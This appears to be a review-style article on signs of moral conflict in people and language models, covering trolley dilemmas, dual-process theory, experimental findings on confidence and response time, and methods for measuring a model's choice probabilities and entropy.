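# Signs of conflict between intuition and reflection in language models facing moral dilemmas

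## Moral conflict, two kinds of thinking, and how a language model answers

A moral dilemma is a choice in which serious moral considerations support different options. People facing one tend to answer with less confidence, take longer, and sometimes change their minds. Psychologists interpret these signs as evidence of two competing responses. According to one influential theory, one response is quick and intuitive and the other is slower and more reflective. Language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give verdicts on moral dilemmas when users ask, and researchers can look for comparable signs in the text and in the probabilities used to generate it. A measurable sign of conflict, such as a lower confidence rating or a changed answer, is a *conflict marker*.

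### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the research uses the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge* case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off it. The stranger's body will stop the trolley, and he will die. In both cases, intervening kills one person and saves five.

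People support the sacrifice more often in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the switch case drew more support in every country.

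Two differences between the cases help explain the gap. In the footbridge case, the stranger's death is the means of saving the five, while in the switch case, the death is a foreseeable side effect. Pushing also takes personal force against the victim, unlike flipping a switch. A third variant, the *loop* case, partly separates the two factors. The bystander still only flips a switch, but the side track curves back towards the five, so the one person's body stops the trolley. Support averaged 72%, closer to the switch case than to the footbridge case. This suggests the push matters a good deal, though many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended or merely foreseen.

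The near-even split over the footbridge depends on who is asked and when. The visitors to the website selected themselves, and of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about their background, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32. Earlier experiments found a consensus against pushing. Awad and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over the decades, to about 45 to 60% among participants born after 1990. In a group where nearly everyone refuses to push, the footbridge case might well divide people less than the switch case does. The stable finding is that people accept the push less readily than the switch.

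### Greene's dual-process model

The best-known explanation is the dual-process model, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed in experiments with colleagues and later in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*. In the model's simplest form, the thought of harming someone "up close and personal" sets off a quick, automatic, negative emotional response, which Greene compares to an alarm and which favours refusing. Slower reasoning weighs the costs and benefits and favours whatever saves more lives. In the switch case the harm is remote, so the alarm is weak or absent and the slower reasoning usually determines the answer. In the footbridge case both responses are active and favour opposite answers, so a person who decides to push must first override the alarm, which takes time.

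Greene illustrates the model with two cases about killing a baby. In one, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. Its parent can smother it, or let the soldiers hear it and kill everyone, including the baby. People disagree about this case, and nearly all of them take a long time to decide. In the other, a teenage girl considers killing her unwanted newborn, and everyone Greene and his colleagues tested quickly said this was wrong. On Greene's account, both cases trigger the alarm, but only the crying baby case creates a serious conflict, because it also has a strong cost-benefit argument for killing the baby.

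Philosophers call a judgement *deontological* if it rests on rules, rights or duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and *consequentialist* (or, in most of the psychological literature, *utilitarian*) if it rests on outcomes alone. Greene uses the labels more loosely, counting a judgement as consequentialist if it favours a characteristically consequentialist conclusion, whatever produced it. This is convenient for experiments, but someone who says to push the stranger off the footbridge out of indifference to him gets the same label as someone who weighed the lives with care. Likewise, a utilitarian verdict from a language model is not, on its own, evidence that the model reasoned about consequences.

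In the dual-process model, the two processes also operate independently rather than as opposite ends of one scale. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) stress this independence in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, and attribute the conflict between the processes to the structure of sacrificial dilemmas. Someone can care a great deal about both saving lives and not harming anyone, and feel no tension until a question forces a choice between them.

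The experimental evidence for the model is mixed, and its author has changed his position. In a short commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) finds "compelling" the case that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, though he still holds that they produce conflicting emotional and rational responses. The claim that two responses compete is separate from the claim that one arrives first and the other can revise it, and only the latter describes an *intuitive–deliberative split*.

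### Three meanings of "high-conflict"

Researchers often describe a dilemma as "high-conflict", and the phrase can mean at least three things:

- moral principles favour opposite choices;
- people disagree about what to do;
- the decision feels hard to the person making it.

People often feel doubt when moral principles conflict, but not always, as another case that Thomson discussed shows. A doctor has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. Should the doctor kill the healthy patient by taking his organs against his will? The principles conflict just as they do on the footbridge, with five lives on one side and a prohibition on killing on the other, yet hardly anyone is in doubt. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* (Bialek and Terbeck, 2016) describes a pilot experiment in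 which one participant out of almost 200 would carry out the transplant. More than 60% of the same people were willing to pull the lever in the trolley case or to divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one.

The transplant case also shows how much a dilemma's classification depends on the method of sorting. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas involving personal harm to patients with brain damage and to two comparison groups of twelve people each. They classed eight dilemmas as low-conflict because the comparison groups agreed on them completely or with a single dissenter. They classed the other thirteen as high-conflict, and healthy participants took significantly longer over those. This method makes the transplant low-conflict and the footbridge high-conflict, although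 both set five lives against one and independent raters gave the two proposed actions the same average score for emotional aversion, 6.0 on a seven-point scale. The low-conflict group also includes quite different cases, such as leaving an injured man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats, where there is no weighty reason to leave him.

In work on language models, it is clearest to call a dilemma *high-conflict* only when weighty moral considerations favour opposite choices, and to measure agreement and difficulty separately. By this definition the transplant case is high-conflict, and the upholstery case is *low-conflict* because the moral considerations clearly favour one choice. A model that rejects the transplant with near certainty gives the same answer as almost everyone, so its confidence is not evidence that it lacks something people have. A *no-conflict control* rewrites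 a dilemma so that both principles favour the same choice. For example, if pushing the stranger would kill five people to save one, the prohibition on killing and the count of lives both favour leaving him alone, while most of the story and its unpleasant detail stay the same.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network converts the tokens of the prompt into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, and passes them through many layers. At the end it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

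$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the *temperature*. In *sampling*, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. It repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

Suppose a prompt describes the footbridge case and asks for "A" (push) or "B" (do not push). At a temperature of 1, the model might give B a probability of 0.60 and A a probability of 0.15. The remaining 0.25 would go to other tokens, including words that open a refusal or a longer discussion. To get the *choice probability*, a researcher can divide the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.75, which gives 80% for B and 20% for A. This is reasonable, but it discards the other 0.25, some of which may have belonged to answers that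 decline to choose.

Where a company does not disclose token probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the counts depend heavily on the temperature. In the example, the odds of B over A are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94% against 6%. Doubling it instead reduces the odds to their square root, 2 to 1, or about 67% against 33%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so a hundred repetitions would normally give B a hundred times and the counts would not show the 20% for A. An unvarying answer can therefore result from the temperature setting and reveal little about the underlying probabilities.

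A model can also write before it answers. The text it produces while working towards a verdict is its *reasoning trace*. Every token of the trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the trace can raise or lower the probability of each verdict. Many current systems can run the same model in an *instant mode*, with little or no reasoning first, and in a *thinking mode*, with reasoning switched on. The choice probability in thinking mode is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

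$$P(\text{verdict}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace}) \times P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{trace})$$

If 80% of the traces lead firmly to B and 20% lead firmly to A, each trace ends with one answer nearly certain, and a researcher can see the split only by sampling many traces. The same network produces answers in both instant mode and thinking mode, and evidence is needed to determine whether the two modes differ in the way that intuition and deliberation do in the psychological theory.

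Training determines the scores. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and match preferences, typically using example answers and ratings of which of two answers is better. This stage can change both the model's verdicts and how it presents them. Rewarding balanced replies tends to produce a model that presents both sides of a hard case, while rewarding decisive replies may produce lopsided choice probabilities. Either can happen without two responses competing inside the network, which makes the markers of conflict hard to interpret.

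### Choice entropy

Researchers need a single number for how evenly a model's probability is spread over the options. *Choice entropy* supplies it:

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

The measure, in bits, is the sum of each option's probability $p$ times the base-2 logarithm of $p$, with the sign reversed. With two options, it ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely.

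| Split | First option | Second option | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 80/20 | 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.26 | 0.20 × 2.32 = 0.46 | 0.72 bits |
| 95/5 | 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.07 | 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 | 0.29 bits |
| 99/1 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.07 | 0.08 bits |

Entropy does not fall in proportion to the change in probabilities. A model that moves from 50/50 to 80/20 has acquired a strong preference, but its entropy falls by only 0.28 bits. The smaller move from 80/20 to 95/5 lowers it by 0.43. Temperature also affects entropy. The earlier 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.32 bits at half the temperature and 0.92 at double. A third option, such as flipping a coin, raises the maximum to 1.58 bits. Comparisons therefore make sense only between dilemmas with the same number of options and the same settings.

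The formula can also be applied to a group of people. The website averages of 81% and 51% correspond to about 0.70 bits for the switch case and almost exactly 1 bit for the footbridge. These figures measure disagreement between people, so a group can reach 1 bit even if every member is certain. For a model, the figure measures the spread of answers from one system. A high value still has more than one possible cause, since a choice between two identical tins of soup can also produce 1 bit.

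### The markers and the human measures they imitate

Each marker of conflict in a language model roughly corresponds to one in humans. Bialek and Terbeck note that people who give a believable but illogical answer to a reasoning problem report lower confidence and take longer than they do on a version where belief and logic don't conflict. Greene's team reported in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) that difficult personal dilemmas activate brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control, including the anterior cingulate cortex, which Greene associates with conflict between responses.

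Response time, the most familiar of the human measures, has no close equivalent. A standard network does roughly the same amount of computation for each new token, however hard the question is, so the nearest substitute is the length of the reasoning trace. The other markers have closer counterparts:

| Marker in a model | How researchers obtain it | Human measure it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| High choice entropy | From token probabilities or repeated samples | Inconsistent answers from one person; more loosely, disagreement within a group |
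| Opposed internal representations | With a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from internal activations | Brain activity during difficult dilemmas |
| *Verdict flip* between instant and thinking mode | By giving one model the same dilemma in both modes | Answers under time pressure compared with answers after reflection |
| *Reversal* within a reasoning trace | By reading the trace, or by *token forcing*, which makes the model answer at once at a chosen point | A change of mind during deliberation |
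| Low *stated confidence* | By asking the model for a rating in words or numbers | Confidence ratings |
| *Hedging* and *indecision* | By recording verdicts with qualifications, replies that present both sides without choosing, and choices of an option that declines to decide | Reluctance to commit to an answer |

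## How psychologists detect conflict in people's moral judgements

A confidence rating of 4 out of 7 is hard to interpret on its own, because the person may feel torn between two principles, find the story far-fetched, or give middling ratings to everything. Psychologists therefore compare ratings for two closely matched kinds of dilemma, one that sets moral principles against each other and one that does not. They treat the difference in ratings as the sign of conflict.

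### A dilemma and its control

The usual design runs as follows:

1. The participant reads a conflict dilemma, such as the switch case.
2. On another trial, the participant reads a no-conflict control, made by swapping the numbers in a different story of the same type. In the control for the switch case, the trolley is heading for one person and the lever would send it into five.
3. After each story, the participant gives a verdict, yes or no.
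4. The participant then rates their confidence in the verdict, and the software records how long the verdict took.

In the control version of each story, both principles favour "no", and little else changes. Each story appears equally often in both versions, so a confusing or upsetting story affects both averages alike. If people are still less confident about the conflict versions, the most likely reason is that the two principles disagree.

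The comparison is clearest for people who refuse the sacrifice, because they answer "no" to both dilemmas. People who accept it answer "yes" to the conflict dilemma and "no" to the control, and they might be less sure about acting than about not acting. Researchers also exclude the few answers that accept killing five to save one, since neither principle supports them.

People who refuse are also the more interesting group for theory. If they respond by quick intuition alone, without weighing the lives, swapping the numbers should not affect their confidence. If they are less confident on the conflict version, they must have registered that refusing would lead to more deaths.

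### Doubt under a memory load

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, used this design to distinguish between three versions of the dual-process model. They call fast, effortless thinking System 1 and slow thinking that draws on working memory System 2. The three versions differ on what happens at the start of a decision, so they predict different results when a second task occupies a person's working memory.

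| Version | At the start of the decision | Doubt in people who refuse? | Does a memory load reduce the doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | An intuition against harm; deliberation about lives saved may follow | No | There is none to reduce |
| Parallel | An intuition against harm, and deliberation about lives saved | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid | Two intuitions, one against harm and one in favour of saving more lives; deliberation may follow | Yes | No |

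An earlier study by the same two psychologists, without the cognitive load added in the 2017 studies, had already provided evidence against the serial version. It found that people who refused the sacrifice were slower and less confident on conflict dilemmas than on controls.

Each participant read four stories, two as conflict dilemmas and two as controls. After the background to each story, a pattern of dots appeared on a four-by-four grid. The high-load group saw five scattered dots for two seconds, and the low-load group saw four dots in a line for one second. Participants had to remember the pattern while they read the rest of the story, gave a verdict and filled in the ratings. They then picked the pattern from four options. The crucial choice in the story appeared only after the dots, so nobody could work out an answer before the load began.

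In the first study, people said what they would do. In the second, they judged whether the action was morally acceptable, in case imagining themselves pulling the lever had heightened the conflict. The third study replaced the confidence rating with more direct ratings of how hard the decision was and how conflicted people felt. All ratings used seven-point scales.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
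|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 261 | 189 | 200 |
| People analysed | 191 | 141 | 151 |
| "Yes" to conflict dilemmas | 80% | 66% | 71% |
| "Yes" to controls | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| Rating | Confidence | Confidence | Difficulty and felt conflict, averaged |
| Conflict minus control, people who refused | −0.66 | −0.64 | +0.60 |
| Conflict minus control, people who accepted | −0.33 | −0.60 | +0.64 |
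| Detectable effect of load on that difference | None | None | None |

In all three studies, people who refused the sacrifice showed more doubt when refusing meant more deaths, and the high load did not reduce this difference. Białek and De Neys favour the hybrid version, in which people grasp the case for saving more lives without having to deliberate. Deliberation may still help people decide, since the high load in the first study made them less willing to sacrifice one person for several.

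The averages hide considerable variation between stories. In the plane dilemma, a missile is about to hit an airliner carrying fifty people, and diverting the airliner would expose another with ten on board. Under low load in Study 1, mean confidence in the conflict version was 3.43 for people who refused to divert the airliner and 4.97 for people who agreed to. People who refused in the control version averaged 5.52, more than two points above those who refused in the conflict version, but the 3.43 figure probably comes from only about nine people. In the trolley dilemma under the same conditions, people who refused were slightly more confident in the conflict version, at 5.33 against 5.14. When Białek and De Neys pooled the three studies, confidence was lower in the conflict version of all four stories, so the plane result is an extreme case of a real but modest effect.

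The effect is also weaker among people who answered most consistently. Across the three studies, 79 participants refused the sacrifice in both of their conflict dilemmas. In that group, the difference between conflict and control dilemmas was barely significant overall (p = 0.049) and not significant in any single study. Some of the doubt participants showed in the main results therefore comes from people who refused one sacrifice and accepted the other, and who may have been close to undecided in general.

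The finding about memory load rests on the absence of an effect, which is harder to establish than its presence. Białek and De Neys calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one statistical model than another. It favoured a model with only a conflict effect over one that also included load, by at least 32 to 1. But the larger model had two extra terms, a general effect of load and a change in the conflict effect under load, and only the second matters here. A narrower comparison, based on their supplementary tables, gives decent but much weaker evidence against that second term, between 3 to 1 and 9 to 1 depending on the group.

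The dot task may also not have been demanding enough to suppress deliberation. The high load lowered acceptance of the sacrifice in Study 1 but not in Studies 2 and 3, so the later studies give no independent evidence that it suppressed deliberation. But the same task had disrupted deliberation in several earlier experiments on logic and probability, and the confidence results stayed the same when Białek and De Neys included the people they had excluded for poor recall of the dots.

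Response time, the best-known marker of conflict, was a much worse measure of it than the ratings. A researcher who recorded only response times would have concluded that most of these participants felt no conflict. People who refused took no longer over conflict dilemmas than over controls in any of the three studies. People who accepted were slower in only one condition, the low-load group of Study 2, where they averaged about 21 seconds on conflict dilemmas and 17 on controls. The measured time included reading the second half of the story, which could easily have hidden a difference of a second or two.

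### Answering twice

If deliberation corrects an intuition, it ought to be possible to catch the intuition first. In the two-response design, participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then think the problem over and answer again. Bago and De Neys (2019) applied it to moral dilemmas in *The intuitive greater good*. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, summarise the results as shares of all pairs of answers:

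| First answer | Second answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | about 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | about 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | about 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | about 5% (the remainder) |

About 16% of the pairs therefore contain a change of answer. The 11% that moved from deontological to utilitarian fit the idea that deliberation corrects an intuition. But about 87% of the utilitarian second answers had already been utilitarian before the extra thinking time.

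Quinlan and Cohen take this as evidence that speed doesn't predict the kind of answer, which seems right. The table still gives dual-process theory some support. If people were merely being inconsistent, roughly as many answers should have moved in each direction, but about twice as many moved towards the utilitarian side. About half of the deontological first answers changed, compared with around one in sixteen of the utilitarian ones. People do seem to correct their first answers in the direction the theory predicts, but not often enough to explain most utilitarian verdicts.

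A second answer that matches the first is also ambiguous. The person may have reconsidered and reached the same verdict, not reconsidered at all, or wanted to look consistent. Because the design measures changes of verdict, it can miss a strong pull towards the other option that doesn't change the person's answer.

In a similar experiment, Cummins and Cummins (2012, *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*) had 65 students answer each of twenty dilemmas within six seconds and then again with no time limit. The students gave more utilitarian answers the second time only on dilemmas with what the experimenters called high decisional conflict. The paper reports the share of utilitarian answers at each stage but not how many students changed their minds, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

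Cummins and Cummins applied the label "high decisional conflict" only to dilemmas that had taken a separate group of 189 students a long time to answer and had divided their opinion, not to every clash of weighty principles. These included the crying baby dilemma and Sophie's Choice, in which a parent must choose one child to die or lose both. The footbridge case did not qualify. Only 15% of the students with unlimited time approved of the push, and answers took 3.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for Sophie's Choice.

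Greene's original model places the conflict in cases where someone uses personal force to cause an intended death, but response times fit this poorly. Students with unlimited time answered such cases in 4.3 seconds on average, and took 6.2 seconds when the death was a side effect and involved no personal force. The effect of extra time also fits the model poorly. When Cummins and Cummins sorted the dilemmas by intention and personal force, extra time raised the share of utilitarian second answers from 48% to 54% in the side-effect cases, but did not raise it in the cases of intended, forceful harm.

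The wording of the question also mattered. Half the students judged whether it was appropriate to take the action, and the other half whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to take it. Averaged over all the dilemmas, utilitarian answers rose with extra time only in the second group, from 42% to 47%. Questions about refusing are harder to understand, so some of those students may have changed their answers because they had first misread the question. The effect specific to high-conflict dilemmas did not depend on the wording, so it is the more robust result.

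Cummins and Cummins tested the emotional part of Greene's account. If a negative feeling drives people to refuse, pleasant feelings should weaken the refusal. The researchers had 45 students rate photographs of attractive houses just before giving their verdicts. In this group, 20% approved of smothering the crying baby, compared with 40% in a group that saw no photographs. This was the opposite of the predicted effect. Cummins and Cummins suggest that fast refusals may come from a simple rule, such as never to harm someone on purpose, and that emotion may have little to do with them.

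### Following the mouse

One recorded answer, or even two, doesn't show how a participant reached a decision. Mouse-tracking provides some of this information. The participant moves the pointer from the centre of the screen to one of two options in the upper corners, and the software records the path. A path that bends towards "yes" before reaching "no" suggests that the participant was somewhat attracted to "yes", while a straight path to "no" suggests little attraction.

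Koop (2013) ran the best-known studies of this kind on moral dilemmas. According to Białek and De Neys, paths curved more on conflict dilemmas than on controls, and the extra curvature was just as large whether people chose the deontological or the utilitarian option. A serial process should produce more curvature for utilitarian choices, because people who made them would often head for the deontological option first and then turn back. People who chose the deontological option would not need to turn back. Gürçay and Baron later replicated Koop's result.

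Curvature is only an indirect sign of a change of mind, because a gentle bend on every trial can produce the same average as a few sharp turns among many straight lines. Gentle bends would indicate a steady pull from the other option throughout, while sharp turns would be true reversals, in which someone starts towards one verdict and ends at the other. In either case, the symmetry between the two groups is evidence against a process with a fixed order of responses, which would not predict it.

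### One process or two

Low confidence, slow answers and curved computer-mouse movements all show that a person has some inclination towards each option. Several psychologists argue that a single process of weighing the options would produce all three signs.

In *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement* (2017), Gürçay and Baron hold that both responses are usually available from the outset, and that the person compares them. Their explanation of response times relies on relative difficulty. Some dilemmas discourage the sacrifice more than others, because they offer a smaller benefit or involve a greater harm, and some people are readier than others to break a moral rule for the greater good. (Baron and Gürçay call this readiness "ability", as if the dilemma were a test item, without meaning that accepting the sacrifice is the right answer.) A common formula from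 the theory of testing captures the idea:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the person's readiness and $d$ is the difficulty of the dilemma. The person has a 50% chance of accepting when the two are equal, an 88% chance when $a$ is 2 higher than $d$, and a 12% chance when $a$ is 2 lower. On this account, people also decide slowly when $a$ and $d$ are close and quickly when they are far apart, whichever way they answer.

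This explains how utilitarian answers can be slower on average without any override. In a dilemma where most people reject the utilitarian option, many of those who reject it are far from their tipping point and answer quickly. The few who accept it are mostly close to theirs, so they answer slowly. The pattern reverses in a dilemma where most people accept the option. The fair test is to compare response times where the two answers are equally likely. A model in which deliberation must override an intuition predicts that utilitarian answers will still be slower in this comparison, while the relative-difficulty account predicts no difference. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) reports that Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis of 26 data sets, also from 2017, favoured their relative-difficulty account.

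The history of Greene's first response-time result supports the same conclusion. In 2001, he and his colleagues reported that people were especially slow to approve of up-close, personal harm. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data one dilemma at a time and found that the pattern came from a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the harm. The pattern disappeared when those dilemmas were excluded.

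Greene replied by shifting attention from personal harm to the contrast between utilitarian and deontological answers in high-conflict dilemmas. He could cite a 2008 experiment in which participants read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key at every 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, an asymmetry that relative difficulty does not obviously predict. However, the task did not change how many people chose each answer. Quinlan and Cohen also point to a later study by Tinghög and colleagues (2016), with more than 1,400 participants, in which neither cognitive load nor time pressure changed the verdicts. That study does not contradict the effect on speed, but it removes much of the reason for thinking that utilitarian verdicts depend on deliberation.

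Rosas and colleagues developed a related account, in which decision conflict depends on a person's moral leanings and on how strongly the dilemma favours the sacrifice. They wrote dilemmas that involve killing someone up close but differ in the argument for doing it. In the dilemma with the weakest argument, the reader can push a bystander with a nosebleed into a shark pool to save five swimmers. In other versions, the killing would save 100,000 people, or the victim is doomed anyway or is about to throw a grenade into a crowd. Three samples, of 100, 80 and 284 people, rated how right or wrong the killing was and how much conflict they had felt, each on a four-point scale.

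People who answered "totally wrong" or "totally right" reported less conflict than people who chose one of the two middle options. In the shark dilemma, people who leaned towards approval felt more conflicted than those who leaned towards disapproval, but in the grenade dilemma they felt less conflicted. The simplest dual-process account predicts that conflict will barely change from case to case, because each case sets off the same alarm about killing and offers the same kind of benefit.

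The evidence only partly fits the theory. Conflict was clearly lower in the cases that most strongly favoured the sacrifice, but the difference between the shark dilemma, at the other end of the range, and the middle cases was not significant. The middle options on the scale, "more wrong than right" and "more right than wrong", are already hedged answers, so their link with felt conflict comes partly from measuring the same attitude twice. Rosas and colleagues measured response times properly only in the sample of 80, and these did not follow the pattern of the conflict ratings. Some people who answered "totally right" took a long time but reported little conflict.

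A defender of the dual-process model can accept most of this. The intuitive alarm may be weaker when the victim is holding a grenade, and the case for acting is surely stronger with 100,000 lives at stake. If each response can vary in strength, a dual-process model also predicts the most conflict when the two are evenly matched. Rosas and colleagues allow that the models might be combined, but point out that the two explanations would still compete to explain the same data. As a dual-process model borrows more from the conflict model, its second process explains less.

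Quinlan and Cohen object more broadly that most of the evidence for two processes is circular. To call a "yes" utilitarian and infer utilitarian reasoning from it, a researcher has to assume that people use only two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to its own verdict, and that nobody makes a mistake in applying either. If any of these assumptions is false, a 50/50 split in the verdicts might come from guessing, a third kind of reasoning, or a single error-prone process.

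Quinlan and Cohen's alternative is psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop. A person facing a dilemma tries to pick the option with the higher value, but perceives each value with noise, as a range rather than a point. The mind repeatedly samples from these ranges and adds up the evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The more the ranges overlap, the slower and more variable the choice is. The model treats reluctance to push the man off the footbridge as a bias that starts the process closer to the threshold for doing nothing. Quinlan and Cohen state that the model accounts for over 90% of the variance in choices and response times in the experiments it has been applied to.

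The theory directly accounts for slow and inconsistent answers, and it can be extended to confidence. In a conflict dilemma, the number of lives favours acting while the bias favours doing nothing. In the control, both favour doing nothing. Someone adding up evidence in this way would be less sure about the conflict version, whether or not they also had dots to remember. The running total can also drift towards one option before ending at the other, which would bend the path of the person's mouse.

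The objection applies most strongly to studies that infer how people reached a verdict from the verdict itself. The drop in confidence that Białek and De Neys measured does not depend on that inference, because they compared "no" answers with other "no" answers. The dual-process model also rules out some results, at least in its serial version, which implied that people who refuse the sacrifice would feel no doubt. The experiments found that they did. The hybrid version is much harder to refute, since it allows either answer to come first and a change in either direction. Quinlan and Cohen can therefore fairly ask its defenders to name a pattern of data that would prove them wrong.

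A dual-process theorist can reply by asking where the bias against pushing comes from. If it reflects an aversion to harming people, then two different considerations still conflict, whatever mechanism adds them up. Gürçay and Baron's account is close to this, since both responses are available and in conflict from the start. The remaining dispute is whether the considerations come from two distinct kinds of thinking. Confidence ratings, response times and mouse paths are poorly suited to settling it because they measure how closely matched the options are. Evidence that one response comes before the other, such as a first answer that the person later changes, bears more directly on a split between intuition and deliberation, but only a minority of answers in the two-response data show this pattern.

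### Letting people decline to choose

All of these experiments force a choice between two verdicts, so people who feel torn and cannot decide still have their answers recorded as an ordinary "yes" or "no". In *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer add a third response that lets people skip a dilemma if they feel conflicted.

Some psychologists create control versions of a dilemma by changing what people gain from the harm, rather than by swapping the numbers. One person is always sacrificed for the sake of five, but in the control versions the five gain something trivial, such as relief from mild discomfort. Consequences and moral rules then both count against the harm. Each story also has a version in which an assistant has already selected the harmful action and the participant decides whether to stop it. Following the rule against harm then requires the participant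 to step in, so a habit of doing nothing can't be mistaken for following the rule.

A skip might mean that the person feels pulled both ways, or that neither consideration moves them much. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer separate the two with a statistical model. When consequences and rules agree, the only route to a skip is for neither to determine the answer. When they disagree, there is a second route, in which the person notices the conflict and fails to resolve it:

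$$P(\text{skip} \mid \text{agree}) = (1-C)(1-N)\,S$$

$$P(\text{skip} \mid \text{disagree}) = \text{Con}\,(1-\text{Res}) + (1-\text{Con})(1-C)(1-N)\,S$$

$C$ and $N$ are the chances that consequences and norms (moral rules) take hold, and $S$ is the chance of skipping when neither does. $\text{Con}$ is the chance of noticing a conflict and $\text{Res}$ the chance of resolving it. With invented values of 0.4 for $C$, 0.5 for $N$ and 0.3 for $S$, people would skip 9% of the dilemmas where consequences and rules agree. If they notice half of the conflicts and resolve 80% of those, they would skip 14.5% of the dilemmas where the two disagree, and 10 of those 14.5 points would come from unresolved conflict. (The full model lets $C$ and $N$ differ between versions of a story, because a trivial benefit and five lives are unlikely to move people equally.)

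In an earlier, widely used version of this model, consequences determine the answer whenever they influence the judgement, and rules matter only when consequences do not. That version gives no reason why people should feel more torn when the two disagree, but Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that experienced conflict differed between the conditions. When they compared response formats directly, the evidence favoured letting people opt out over the traditional forced choice.

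## Uncertainty in the probabilities a model gives its choices

A language model comes closest to expressing doubt when it splits its probability between the choices. A model that gives 55% to pushing the stranger off the footbridge and 45% to leaving him alone will often contradict itself when a researcher samples its answer again, much as an undecided person might. Researchers have measured such splits on thousands of moral scenarios. The splits are fairly easy to measure but hard to interpret, because they also depend on morally irrelevant details, such as which option comes first, and because training can shift them without changing the moral arguments for either option.

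### Reading a token or counting answers

If the software exposes token probabilities, a researcher can get a model to answer in one token and read the probabilities directly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, told models to reply only with "A" or "B" and added together the probabilities of tokens for the same answer, such as a letter with and without a space before it. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, started each reply for the model with the word "Case", so the next token almost had to be "1" or "2". Those two tokens took 98.4% of the probability on average, so the others could be ignored with very little loss.

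A model may instead express its choice in a sentence. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the probability of an action as the total probability of all texts that express that choice. "B", "I refuse" and "I would not assist her" can all count towards the same action. Nobody can list all such texts, so the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and used matching rules to assign each one to an action.

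Counting answers gives a coarser measurement, and small samples tend to make a model look more certain than it is. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten answers per version of the question for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones. All ten answers will agree about 11% of the time if the true split is 80/20, and about 60% of the time if it is 95/5.

The treatment of refusals has the opposite effect. Scherrer and colleagues discarded invalid answers and recorded a 50/50 split if a version of the question produced no valid answer. A model that declines to choose then looks as uncertain as possible. The distortion is probably minor, because the models refused only a small set of scenarios and a simple instruction was usually enough to get an answer, but it could be much larger for a model that refuses often.

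### A preference for the letter "A"

Language models often favour an option because of its label or position. Suppose a researcher asks four invented models about the footbridge case twice, once with pushing as option A and once with pushing as option B:

| Model | Probability of pushing when it is "A" | Probability of pushing when it is "B" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies |
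|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Follows the letter | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Leans against pushing, with some preference for "A" | 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Firmly against pushing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |

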